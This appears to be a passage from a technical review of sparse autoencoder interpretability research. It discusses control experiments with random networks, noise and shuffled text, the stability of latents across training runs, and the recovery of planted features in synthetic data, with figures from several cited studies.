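GloVe vectors were easier to describe sparsely than matched Gaussian noise, but the gap was smaller than for the toy data. Passing either set through a random network improved its curve, as in the toy experiment. These tests used one random seed, while the toy experiment used ten.

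The modest sparse structure in the word vectors doesn't rule out preservation, because the GloVe test measures whether a word's vector breaks down into smaller parts, such as "animal" plus "plural". An autoencoder trained on a random transformer doesn't need such parts. It can instead give each common token its own latent and treat the token's vector as a single unit. The GloVe test also includes every word exactly once, so "the" counts no more than the rarest name. In running text, common words recur thousands of times, which makes it worthwhile for an autoencoder to store their vectors.

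The noise control provides some evidence against the idea that transformer layers readily create sparse structure from dense input. If they did, reconstruction should get easier with depth. Heap and colleagues expected noise to become less Gaussian as it passed through the layers, but the reconstruction error in the noise control tended to rise with depth, while it fell in the other networks. This evidence isn't decisive, because the error also depends on the size of the activations and these layers had trained weights. Feeding noise into a transformer with random weights would be a more direct test, but Heap and colleagues did not combine the two controls.

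### Data with few features or none

A reader had asked for this kind of control in a comment on the 2022 interim report. The report had found no dead latents in even the largest autoencoders for a small language model, and Conjecture treated this as very weak evidence that the model had more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. The reader pointed out that an autoencoder could use many latents just to fit noise, and suggested checking for false positives by testing on data that clearly have few features, such as a mixture of a dozen Gaussian clusters or random points in a square. One of the report's authors replied that they would be curious to see the results. They later regretted giving a specific number of features and suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough.

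Suppose the points fill a square with sides of length 1 and a corner at the origin, and the decoder has no offset, as in the interim report. The obvious description uses one latent for horizontal position and one for vertical position. Both fire on every point, and the latent activations add up to 1 on average.

Three latents can also reconstruct every point exactly, and the L1 penalty favours them because their activations add up to only 0.94 on average. One points along the diagonal and fires on every point. The other two point in opposite directions across the diagonal, so one fires on points below it and the other on points above. The three firing rates are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Frequent latents in trained language models also often come in opposite pairs, so such a pair is only weak evidence that a model has learned anything.

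The dozen clusters would be a harder test for TopK. Twelve latents would be enough to identify the cluster, each firing on about 8% of samples if the clusters are equally common. But with $k=32$, the autoencoder must activate 31 other latents on every sample, and these can only describe the noise within each cluster. At a width of 4,096, the remaining latents would have an average firing rate of about 0.76%. If few of them died, the histogram would show thousands of active latents for data with 12 features.

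### Scrambled text

Shuffling the order of tokens would not change the Zipf ramp for single-token latents, because the token counts stay the same. If researchers shuffle tokens within each passage, an article about physics still contains the same physics words, but shuffling across the whole collection of text also removes each passage's topic.

The table gives the expected effect on an autoencoder that was trained on ordinary text and then run on shuffled text:

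| What the latent responds to | Shuffled within passages | Shuffled across all text |
|---|---|---|
| One token in any context | Same rate | Same rate |
| One token in a particular phrase | Much lower | Much lower |
| The topic of a passage | Similar rate | Probably lower |
| Position in the text window | Similar rate | Similar rate |

Latents for phrases would change the most. Suppose "York" makes up 0.01% of the tokens in a text and follows "New" nine times in ten, and a latent fires on "York" only when it follows "New". The latent's firing rate is 0.009%. If "New" makes up 0.1% of the tokens, then after shuffling across all text it precedes "York" only one time in a thousand. The latent's rate falls to $10^{-7}$, which is near the limit of what a sample of 15 million tokens can measure.

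The latents that fire most often might change the least when text is shuffled. Besides the two latents that track how far a text has progressed, Gao and colleagues describe a third in GPT-2 small that fires on about 30% of tokens. Its activation is almost always between 14.6 and 14.8 at the first token of a text, and usually much weaker elsewhere. The strong activation should remain after any shuffle, because there is always a first token. But the weak activations make up nearly all of the 30% and may depend on the words, so the latent's firing rate could still change.

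*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) tested how many latents depend on a single token in a trained model, using a public autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The test tried to predict from individual tokens which inputs would activate each latent. Single tokens could activate 76% of the latents. For 66% of those, or about half of all latents, at least one token matched the prediction. A match means that the token helps to activate the latent, but context may matter too, so half is probably too high an estimate of the share of latents that shuffling the text would leave unaffected.

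Token entropy is also an imperfect guide to whether a latent depends on context. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measured entropy over all the positions where a latent fires, including weak activations, and found two main groups of latents, with low and high entropy. Shuffling should affect the low-entropy group less on average. But a latent that fires only on "the" in mathematical writing has zero entropy and still depends on context, while a latent that fires on many unrelated tokens has high entropy and may not depend on context. Shuffling would show whether each of these latents depends on context.

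No published study appears to report firing rates for an autoencoder on shuffled text. The most similar test is in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026). Researchers often look for "reasoning" latents by picking those that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. These solutions are full of phrases like "let us" and "therefore", so a latent may respond only to the wording. The test inserts such words into text without any reasoning and checks whether the latent fires. The paper argues that wording and reasoning often occur together, and that sparsity pressure can make a latent concentrate on the simpler part of the combined signal. The test shows whether the words are enough to activate a latent, but shuffling would be needed to show whether their order matters.

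The sparsity rule affects what a shuffle can reveal. With TopK, the mean firing rate can't change, so when phrase latents stop firing, others must take their place. With fixed thresholds, the mean can change, and L0 might well rise. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that common token sequences activate fewer latents than rare ones and are reconstructed better. Shuffling makes nearly all sequences rare, so the histogram as a whole could shift toward higher firing rates even though individual phrase latents fire less often.

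Researchers could also train a new autoencoder on the activations for shuffled text. If its histogram matched the one for ordinary text, word order would not be needed to produce that shape, and token counts would become a more likely cause. If the histogram changed, either shuffling might have removed contexts that the network had learned to recognise, or the network might behave strangely on text unlike its training data.

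A random network given the same shuffled text would serve as a control. Its histogram should barely change, because it has not been trained on any text and its latents mostly follow single tokens. A large change in the trained network alone would show that its histogram depends on learned weights, but not whether the change came from lost context or unfamiliar text. Comparing a shuffle within passages to a shuffle across all text would help separate these causes, because both make the text equally ungrammatical but only the first keeps the topic.

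## Frozen random autoencoders and repeated training runs

The controls so far changed the network or its input. Researchers can also keep a trained network's activations the same and change the autoencoder. Fixing some of the autoencoder's weights at random values tests how much a result depends on what the autoencoder learned, and training it again from different random weights tests how much the result depends on where training started. These controls can't show whether the network itself learned anything, because they all use the trained network's activations.

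### Scores with frozen weights

Korznikov and colleagues trained their three frozen autoencoders and fully trained ones on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The Gemma autoencoders had 73,728 latents and the Llama ones 131,072. Besides explained variance, the researchers measured three things:

- **Interpretability.** GPT-4o-mini describes a latent, then uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate it. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5.
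- **Probing.** The test picks the one latent that best indicates a concept, such as positive sentiment, and classifies texts with it. Guessing again scores 0.5.
- **Editing.** The test changes latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, say, and checks that it still has Parisians speaking French.

The frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, these figures take the best frozen version on each measure, and no single version achieved all three. The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160:

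| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.8 of its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and frozen versions. They did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The random directions of the frozen decoder in the table came from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. When they were drawn uniformly from all possible directions instead, the decoder's explained variance fell to 0.43.

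Nobody appears to have published a reply to the paper, but its claims may need qualifying in light of its own figures. A latent's interpretability depends on when it fires, which the encoder determines, and two of the three frozen versions still train the encoder. Their high scores therefore don't show that random latents are interpretable. The version with a frozen encoder is the fairer test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

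The decoder that stays near its random start can also learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 starting directions lying within cosine 0.8 of a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. But a latent can be useful without getting that close. Its direction can be

$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{s}+0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ is the random start and $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction at right angles to it. If $\mathbf{u}$ is a feature's direction, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this latent has learned a lot.

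The editing score sometimes differs little between frozen and fully trained autoencoders. On Llama, one frozen autoencoder failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and a probing score of 0.50, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder of the same type. On layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the measures, not a rejection of autoencoders. To address the objection that latents might represent concepts in groups, they also used the best five latents per concept instead of one. The fully trained autoencoders still led the best frozen version by only 3% to 8%. Training therefore raises the scores somewhat, but a good score on its own is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's features.

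### Firing rates with frozen weights

Freezing a latent's encoder direction $\mathbf{w}$ fixes the order in which tokens would activate it, from the largest value of $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ to the smallest. Training can change only how far down this order the latent fires, but this still allows any firing rate, from never firing to firing on every token.

A frozen random autoencoder could easily produce a hump in the histogram of firing rates as well, because small differences between latents spread their firing rates widely, as they do on noise. With an L0 of 160 and 73,728 latents, the mean firing rate is 0.22%. If the values of $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ are roughly normal, all latents share a threshold, and the standard deviation varies by 10% between latents, about two thirds of the latents would fire at rates between 0.08% and 0.5%. A similar histogram for a fully trained autoencoder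 would therefore not show that it had learned meaningful directions.

Korznikov and colleagues don't report firing-rate histograms that could test this. They do report the share of latents with rates below $10^{-6}$. It was 0.1% for fully trained autoencoders, 0.5% with a frozen decoder and 1% with a frozen encoder, so few latents went unused even with frozen random weights.

The paper also compares trained autoencoders for CLIP, a model of images and text, with completely untrained ones. Both kinds had latents that fired less than 0.1% of the time, so rare latents can exist before any training. The researchers looked at the images that activated these latents. Some of the trained latents had clearer themes, but in two of the four layers many were ambiguous.

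An L1 penalty lets the mean firing rate vary, so freezing the decoder can affect it. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The table gives the average number of active latents per token (here a token is a patch of an image), with the mean firing rate in brackets:

| Activations | Width | Fully trained | Frozen random decoder |
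|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 (9.0%) | 1,177 (19.2%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 (3.6%) | 929 (15.1%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 (2.5%) | 389 (12.7%) |

The frozen decoders used two to five times as many latents and still reconstructed the activations less well. Random directions rarely match the patterns in the data, so the autoencoder must combine more of them.

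Li also trained autoencoders on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations, a stricter control that the toy experiments of Heap and colleagues lacked. For layer 11 of DINOv2, 376 latents were active per noise vector, compared with 76 for real activations, so the mean firing rate was about five times as high on noise with the same width and penalty. This is direct evidence that a firing-rate statistic can detect structure beyond covariance. It does not show that the image model learned that structure, because Li did not test a randomly initialised model.

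### How often a latent reappears

Training the same autoencoder several times shows which latents depend on its random initial weights. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k=64$. They used the same billion tokens in the same order for every run, so the autoencoders differed only in their initial weights.

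The researchers took one autoencoder as the reference and looked for each of its latents in the other 95. A latent with decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ counts as present in another run if any decoder direction $\mathbf{d}'_j$ there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. Its reappearance probability is

$$p_i = P\Big(\max_j \cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}'_j)\ge 0.7\Big)$$

and the estimate is the fraction of the 95 runs in which the latent is present. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if this fraction is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In other words, a stable latent appears in at least 91 of the other runs and an unstable one in at most four. By this definition, 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable. The average probability was about 0.75.

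Early experiments on a six-layer language model had found a similar split. For most latents in a small autoencoder, the closest latent in a larger one was either nearly identical or had a similarity of only about 0.3. The similarities in the poorly matched group were distributed almost the same way as those of random vectors. In that model's 128 dimensions, the best match among 8,192 random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.3, so chance alone can explain the low similarities.

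Repeated runs also bear on Korznikov and colleagues' suggestion that autoencoders may mainly make small adjustments to random directions. After 5% of training, one of their autoencoders had an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, although most decoder directions had barely moved. Suppose two latents in different runs each keep a cosine of 0.8 with their own random starting direction, and the remaining component of each points towards the same feature. Their similarity would be only about $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, well below 0.7.

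Yet on the same layer of Gemma, at a similar width, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 48% of latents were stable. These latents, at least, must have moved much further from their random starts. The two experiments used different sparsity rules, and Korznikov and colleagues looked early in training, so their observation may still hold at that stage.

Similar decoder directions do not guarantee that two latents fire on the same tokens. As a check, Li copied autoencoders so that every latent kept its decoder direction but received another latent's encoder weights. Each latent and its copy had perfect decoder similarity, but removing the original and removing the copy never had closely similar effects on the model's output.

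Conversely, the ultralow latents that Nanda found had scattered decoder directions but nearly the same encoder direction in two runs. A test based on the decoder would probably classify them as unstable, even though they would fire on much the same tokens in each run.

### Rare latents and unimportant latents

In the GPT-2 experiment, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. The mean over all latents was 0.39%, so those between stable and unstable averaged about 0.38%. Unstable latents made up 10% of the autoencoder's latents but accounted for about 5% of its firings.

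A factor of 2.4 is modest on an axis that covers several powers of ten. If both groups had bell-shaped histograms with a standard deviation of half a power of ten, the best cutoff would classify about 65% of latents correctly in an evenly split sample. GPT-5 did better using only the explanations, correctly classifying 88 of 100 latents after seeing 100 labelled examples. Explanations of unstable latents often mention spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while those of stable latents more often describe phrases or grammatical roles.

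Unstable latents might seem unimportant simply because they are rare. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues compared switching off *N* random stable latents with switching off 4*N* random unstable ones. At the average rates, four unstable latents fire on 0.72% of tokens in total, compared with 0.44% for one stable latent, so the test more than compensates for the difference in firing rate. The procedure was:

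1. Set the chosen latents to zero and reconstruct the activations.
2. Measure how much the explained variance falls.
3. Put the reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measure how much worse it predicts the next token.
4. Repeat with ten random choices for each *N*.

Switching off stable latents did far more damage on both measures. The result was similar when the researchers rescaled the reconstruction to its original length, so the damage did not come merely from shortening the vectors.

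The test matches the two groups on total firings, not on the firing rates of individual latents. Some stable latents also fire much more strongly, which could account for part of the difference. Pairing each stable latent with an unstable one of similar rate and strength would be a stricter test. Still, a low firing rate alone does not explain why unstable latents matter so little.

### Different directions in the same subspace

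A latent can be unstable without being random noise, because the autoencoder may find the same region of activation space in every run but divide it into different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents spread over fewer dimensions than stable ones, and that the main dimensions in one run also accounted for much of the variation among unstable latents in other runs.

This fits with the earlier finding that poorly matched latents resemble random vectors. The most unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 450, out of GPT-2's 768. Random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.05 in 450 dimensions and 0.04 in 768, so comparing latents in pairs would hardly reveal that they share a subspace.

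The researchers built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions to test whether a shared subspace is enough to cause instability. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each sample was the sum of eight features, and the researchers trained TopK autoencoders from different random starts to recover the features.

The 80 general features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Twenty directions in a plane are highly redundant, since two are enough to describe any point if their coefficients can be negative. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct the plane about equally well with many different sets of directions. The learned subspaces were still more alike than expected by chance.

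If the eight features were drawn evenly, each fired with probability 8%, whether or not it was in the plane. The stable and unstable features then had the same true firing rate, so geometry alone can make a feature unstable. But a plane, which has two dimensions out of 32, is a much more extreme case than 450 dimensions out of 768. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

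### A randomly initialised GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random initial weights. Over a wide range of similarity thresholds, the trained model kept a large share of stable latents, while the random model's share fell sharply, leaving most of its latents unstable. Explanation scores could still be high for the random model, consistent with Heap and colleagues' results, so they might not have distinguished the two networks as cross-run stability did.

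The collapse probably occurs because GPT-2 has about 50,000 vocabulary items and the autoencoder has only 16,384 latents, so it cannot give each token its own latent and must group unrelated tokens. With random vectors, many groupings would work about equally well, and the choice could depend on the random start. A latent for one group might be easy to explain in one run and absent from the next.

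The paper's appendix on this control gives explanation scores but no firing rates. The mean rate is the same for both networks, so it does not reflect the large difference in stability.

In the random network, frequent latents may still be more stable than rare ones. A very common token contributes so much to the reconstruction error that training pushes every run to represent it accurately. Firing rate and stability could then be linked without any learned features. Plotting reappearance probability against firing rate for both networks would show whether this link appears.

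### Conflicting results on firing rate

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found a more complicated pattern than the common view, repeated in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that frequent latents tend to be stable while rare ones vary between runs. They trained nine autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. They call a latent shared if its encoder and decoder directions both match the same latent in another run, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared between the first two runs, and about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

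The latents that fired most often appeared in all nine runs, and those that fired least often appeared in only one. But between these extremes, firing rates seemed to fall as similarity rose, and many latents without a counterpart in another run fired more often than latents that appeared in all nine.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, studied the same language model but found a steady rise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the residual stream and measured the similarity between matched decoder directions:

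| Firing rate | Latents | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ to $2.4\times10^{-6}$ | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| $2.4\times10^{-6}$ to $5.4\times10^{-5}$ | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| $5.4\times10^{-5}$ to $1.2\times10^{-3}$ | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| $1.2\times10^{-3}$ to $2.7\times10^{-2}$ | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| $2.7\times10^{-2}$ to 0.59 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The average rises with each row, but the spread within each row is large. Based on these figures, firing-rate group accounts for only about 6% of the variance in similarity between latents. The most extreme averages come from the first and last rows, which together contain 1% of the latents.

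This wide spread makes the studies easier to reconcile, because they agree about the extremes and a weak relation in the middle could change direction with the set-up. Song and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose both used Pythia-160M, so their disagreement cannot come from the language model. However, they used different parts of the network, different autoencoder widths and different matching rules. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match, so a frequent latent whose decoder direction recurs could still fail their test. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the averages of the most and least stable latents, which could hide a reversal in between.

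Song and colleagues also suggest why rare features might be less stable. They made artificial data with ten groups of 80 features, with group frequencies following Zipf's law. In an autoencoder with only 80 latents, each group's share of the latents was roughly proportional to its probability raised to the power 1.4. By this formula, the most common group would get about 38 latents and the rarest one or two. Which of the rarest group's 80 features the autoencoder represents could then easily depend on the random start.

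### Firing rate as a substitute for stability

The link between firing rate and stability becomes weaker still when one compares different autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues tried several sparsity rules on the same layer of GPT-2, always with 16,384 latents:

| Sparsity rule | L0 | Mean firing rate | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.20% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.39% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
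| TopK | 80 | 0.49% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.35% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| L1 | 62 | 0.38% | 0.3% | 81.0% |

Raising $k$ raises the mean firing rate but makes the latents less stable, whereas within a single autoencoder, latents that fire more often are usually more stable. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between runs at higher $k$. The L1 and TopK autoencoders with similar L0 have almost the same mean rate, but the share of unstable latents is about 30 times as high with TopK. The L1 autoencoder is more stable but reconstructs less accurately, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for TopK.

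The advantage of L1 did not hold in the experiments of Song and colleagues, where TopK autoencoders were more consistent than those with an L1 penalty. The L1 autoencoders had more latents at the lowest firing rates, and these matched poorly, which lowered the average. The L1 autoencoders on GPT-2 may have had fewer such latents. A cluster of very rare latents in a histogram is therefore a reasonable warning that many latents may not recur, but latents may also fail to recur when there is no such cluster.

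Repeated training runs can also produce almost identical mean firing rates from latents that behave quite differently. In Li's autoencoders for layer 6 of DINOv2, the number of active latents per token varied only from 552 to 554 across five runs, although the L1 penalty did not fix this number. To compare individual latents, Li removed a latent from one run and its match from another, then compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the original change. Only 12% of pairs passed.

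Li also tried to predict which pairs would pass. For this layer, comparing only the overall size of the two latents' activations gave 1,102 wrong predictions out of 2,560, while comparing the activations token by token gave 41. Overall size reflects how strongly a latent fires as well as how often, so this isn't a pure test of firing rate. But it suggests that the outcome depends mostly on which tokens activate each latent, which a summary of total activity leaves out.

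Firing rate is therefore a poor measure of stability, although the rarest latents may be unstable. To find out whether a particular latent recurs, researchers need to train the autoencoder again and look for it.

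## Synthetic data with planted feature frequencies

Planted features let researchers compare an autoencoder's firing-rate histogram with the true one. In several experiments, autoencoders found common features more easily than rare ones, and some reconstructed the data fairly well while missing most of the features.

### Making and scoring planted data

Each synthetic sample is a sum of random feature directions, each switched on with a chosen probability and given a random strength. These probabilities determine the shape of the true histogram of feature frequencies. Equal probabilities give a single spike, and Zipf's law gives a ramp that rises towards the rare end. If each feature is less likely than the one before by a constant factor, the histogram is flat on a logarithmic axis, because each tenfold range of frequencies contains the same number of features.

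Most researchers score a planted feature by its cosine similarity to the closest decoder direction, as in comparisons between training runs. They then average the scores over all features, or count the features that exceed a cutoff such as 0.8. The score is never zero in practice, because some latent will be fairly close by chance. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to a given feature typically has a similarity of about 0.35.

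Here too, a matching direction doesn't guarantee matching firings, so the learned histogram may differ from the planted one even when recovery is high.

### Early tests with uneven frequencies

The synthetic data in Conjecture's 2022 report, with 512 features in 256 dimensions, already had uneven feature frequencies. Each feature's probability decayed exponentially with its position in the list. The generator also drew the probabilities for each sample from a correlated distribution, so that some features tended to occur together, and rescaled the probabilities to keep the average number of active features fixed.

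In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) later used a similar generator in which each feature was 1% less likely than the one before. With that decay and five active features per sample, the planted rates would run from about 5% down to 0.03%. On a log scale, their histogram would be flat over a little more than two powers of ten.

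A simple autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered nearly all of the planted directions, although Conjecture's researchers had thought an autoencoder might reconstruct such data well without finding them. This held over almost a tenfold range of penalties, and with one to eight times as many latents as features. The average similarity between planted and learned directions was close to 1, so the autoencoder can have missed few of the rare features, and their rarity was not a serious obstacle in this setting.

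However, the data had only two features per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this makes recovery too easy, because autoencoders for real models often have 32 to 256 latents per dimension.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) compared equal feature frequencies with Zipf frequencies. Their main data had 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active per sample. They matched latents to features one to one and scored each pair by the correlation between the latent's activation and the feature's true strength.

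When the methods were trained on the true strengths or given the true directions, they scored higher with Zipf frequencies than with equal ones. When they had to discover both, their scores fell from 0.7–0.8 with equal frequencies to 0.5–0.6 with Zipf frequencies. The tail of rare features therefore seems to make features harder to find, but not harder to detect once their directions are known.

Two details limit what this test can show about rare latents. The generator also made the rarer features weaker, so either their rarity or their weakness could have caused the drop. With only 16 features, none is very rare. If the generator draws features in proportion to their Zipf weights, even the rarest is active on about 7% of samples, and a latent that fired that often would be among the most frequent in a real autoencoder.

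### Good reconstruction without the tail

Korznikov and colleagues planted much rarer and more crowded features. In both versions of their data, 3,200 features share 100 dimensions, and about 20 are active per sample, with strengths around 1. In the first version, every feature has the same firing rate, 0.625%. In the second, the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic axis from $10^{-5.5}$, or about one sample in 316,000, to $10^{-1.2}$, or 6.3%, with about 740 features for each power of ten.

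They gave the autoencoders the most favorable settings, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders, the last of which train nested groups of latents so that the smallest group must reconstruct the data on its own.

| Design | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, varied rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

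When all features fired at equal rates, BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 at a similarity above 0.8. BatchTopK and the other two unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variance. When the rates varied, all four designs explained about 71%, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. Matryoshka recovered slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

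At the target L0, the mean firing rate equals the planted mean of 0.625% both for an autoencoder that finds nearly every feature and for one that finds three, so it can't be used to tell how many planted features an autoencoder has found.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the poor recovery of rare features to the reconstruction objective, which favours frequent ones. Their settings make it possible to estimate how strong this bias is, although the calculation below is not in their paper. Suppose an autoencoder recovers features strictly in order of frequency. If it finds a fraction $F$ of them, the rarest one it finds has the rate

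$$p^{*}=10^{-1.2-4.3F}$$

because the planted rates span 4.3 powers of ten. The recovered features then supply the following share of all firings:

$$\frac{10^{-1.2}-p^{*}}{10^{-1.2}-10^{-5.5}}$$

| Share of features recovered | Rate of the rarest one recovered | Share of all firings |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.9% | 55% |
| 25% | 0.53% | 92% |
| 43% | 0.089% | 99% |
| 50% | 0.045% | 99.3% |

The 256 features (8%) that fire on more than about 2.9% of samples account for 55% of all firings. An autoencoder that missed the rarer half of the features would lose less than 1% of the firings. Training it to reduce its average error therefore does little to make it learn the rare features.

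The features in this data have similar strengths and fire independently, so each feature's share of the variance is close to its share of the firings. Reconstructing only the top 8% of features, even perfectly, would explain about 54% of the variance. The measured value was 71%, so at least 17 percentage points must come from something else. Either the unmatched latents contribute, or the matched ones also fire when their own features are absent.

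By the same estimate, the features TopK recovered would supply about 99% of the firings, yet it explained only 71% of the variance. The tail features it missed can account for only a small part of the unexplained variance. Most of it must come from errors in which recovered features TopK activates, or how strongly.

In 100 dimensions, an autoencoder can also achieve high explained variance with the wrong directions. For any given vector, the best of 3,200 random directions has a similarity of about 0.35 and so accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length. Repeatedly picking the best direction for the remainder, until 20 are in use, would leave roughly $0.88^{20}$, or 8%, of the squared length. A real encoder chooses all its latents in a single step and does worse, but the estimate helps explain how BatchTopK could account for two thirds of the variance after finding only three features.

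Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on the number of active latents leaves fewer alternative solutions. They also call its advantage an artifact of the simplified data, because on Gemma-2-2B, TopK autoencoders with frozen random weights scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, and the same was true of the other designs. This is weak evidence against TopK, since they argue themselves that such scores can't show whether an autoencoder has found the right features. TopK also recovered features best when they tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features.

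### Varying the length of the tail

Varying the tail of the firing rates in steps can show how heavy it must be to cause problems, which a comparison of equal and varied rates can't. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond SAEs*. They planted between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with a target of 60 active per sample, and set the firing rates by Zipf's law with exponents from 0 (all equal) to 1. They trained each autoencoder for five passes over a million samples.

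The table gives the average similarity between planted features and latents, matched one to one. Random directions would score roughly 0.13.

| Autoencoder | Features | Exponent 0 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| L1 | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| L1 | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
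| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that recovery declines as the number of features grows and as the tail gets steeper. The L1 results mostly fit this conclusion. With 3,072 features, a moderate tail had almost no effect on recovery, but at an exponent of 1 most of the planted directions were not recovered.

The bottom row is an exception to the pattern. With 12,288 features, TopK did better with a tail than without one, and the same was true with 9,216. With equal rates, each of the 12,288 features is active on about 0.5% of samples, and the autoencoder finds almost nothing. At an exponent of 1, about a tenth of the features are active more often than that, which may give the autoencoder something to learn first.

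The same row also casts doubt on TopK's near-perfect result in the equal-rate experiment of Korznikov and colleagues. TopK succeeded in that experiment with 32 features per dimension but scored close to chance in this one with 16. The experiments differ in the number of dimensions and active features, among other things, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Neither result would reliably predict how TopK behaves on a language model.

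Choi and colleagues also tested a method without an encoder. For each sample, it searches for the combination of decoder directions that best reconstructs the data, with a penalty on total activation. It then adjusts the strengths of the chosen directions without the penalty before updating the decoder. This method recovered almost all the planted features in all 16 combinations of size and exponent. The samples therefore contained enough information to find the tail, but the ordinary autoencoders failed to use it.

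Even in the hardest setting, however, the rarest feature was active on about 0.05% of samples, or nearly 500 in a million. More than half of the features in the varied-rate data of Korznikov and colleagues are rarer than that, and the rarest would be active on about three samples in a million. The encoder-free method might miss those too.

### Right directions, wrong firing rates

Even when an autoencoder finds the right directions, its firing rates can be wrong. In one run with 3,072 features and a Zipf exponent of 0.5, the L1 autoencoder had an average similarity of 0.97 with the planted features. But 113 latents were active per sample, compared with 60 planted features, so its mean firing rate was 3.7%, nearly twice the true mean of 2.0%.

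Choi and colleagues then kept the decoder from this run and searched for each sample's best activations without using the encoder. The number of active latents fell to 70, and the average correlation between activations and true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Most of the excess firing therefore came from the encoder.

For TopK, they tried $k$ at 60, 90 and 120 and reported the best setting. In this case it was 90, which made the mean firing rate 50% higher than the true rate. A researcher who chooses $k$ for good recovery may get a firing-rate histogram shifted too far to the right.

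O'Neill and colleagues proved that an encoder with one linear step followed by ReLU can't be exactly right on all sparse inputs if there are more features than dimensions. The argument has three steps:

1. When only feature A is active, the latent for feature B must be silent, so its input from A must be zero or negative.
2. When A and B are active together, B's latent must still report B's full strength. A negative input from A would lower it, so the input from A must be exactly zero.
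3. Each latent must therefore respond to one feature and to no other. This requires as many independent directions as there are features, but the data have fewer dimensions than that.

The theorem concerns exact activation values. A latent could fire on exactly the right samples with slightly wrong strengths, so the proof alone doesn't imply that firing rates are wrong.

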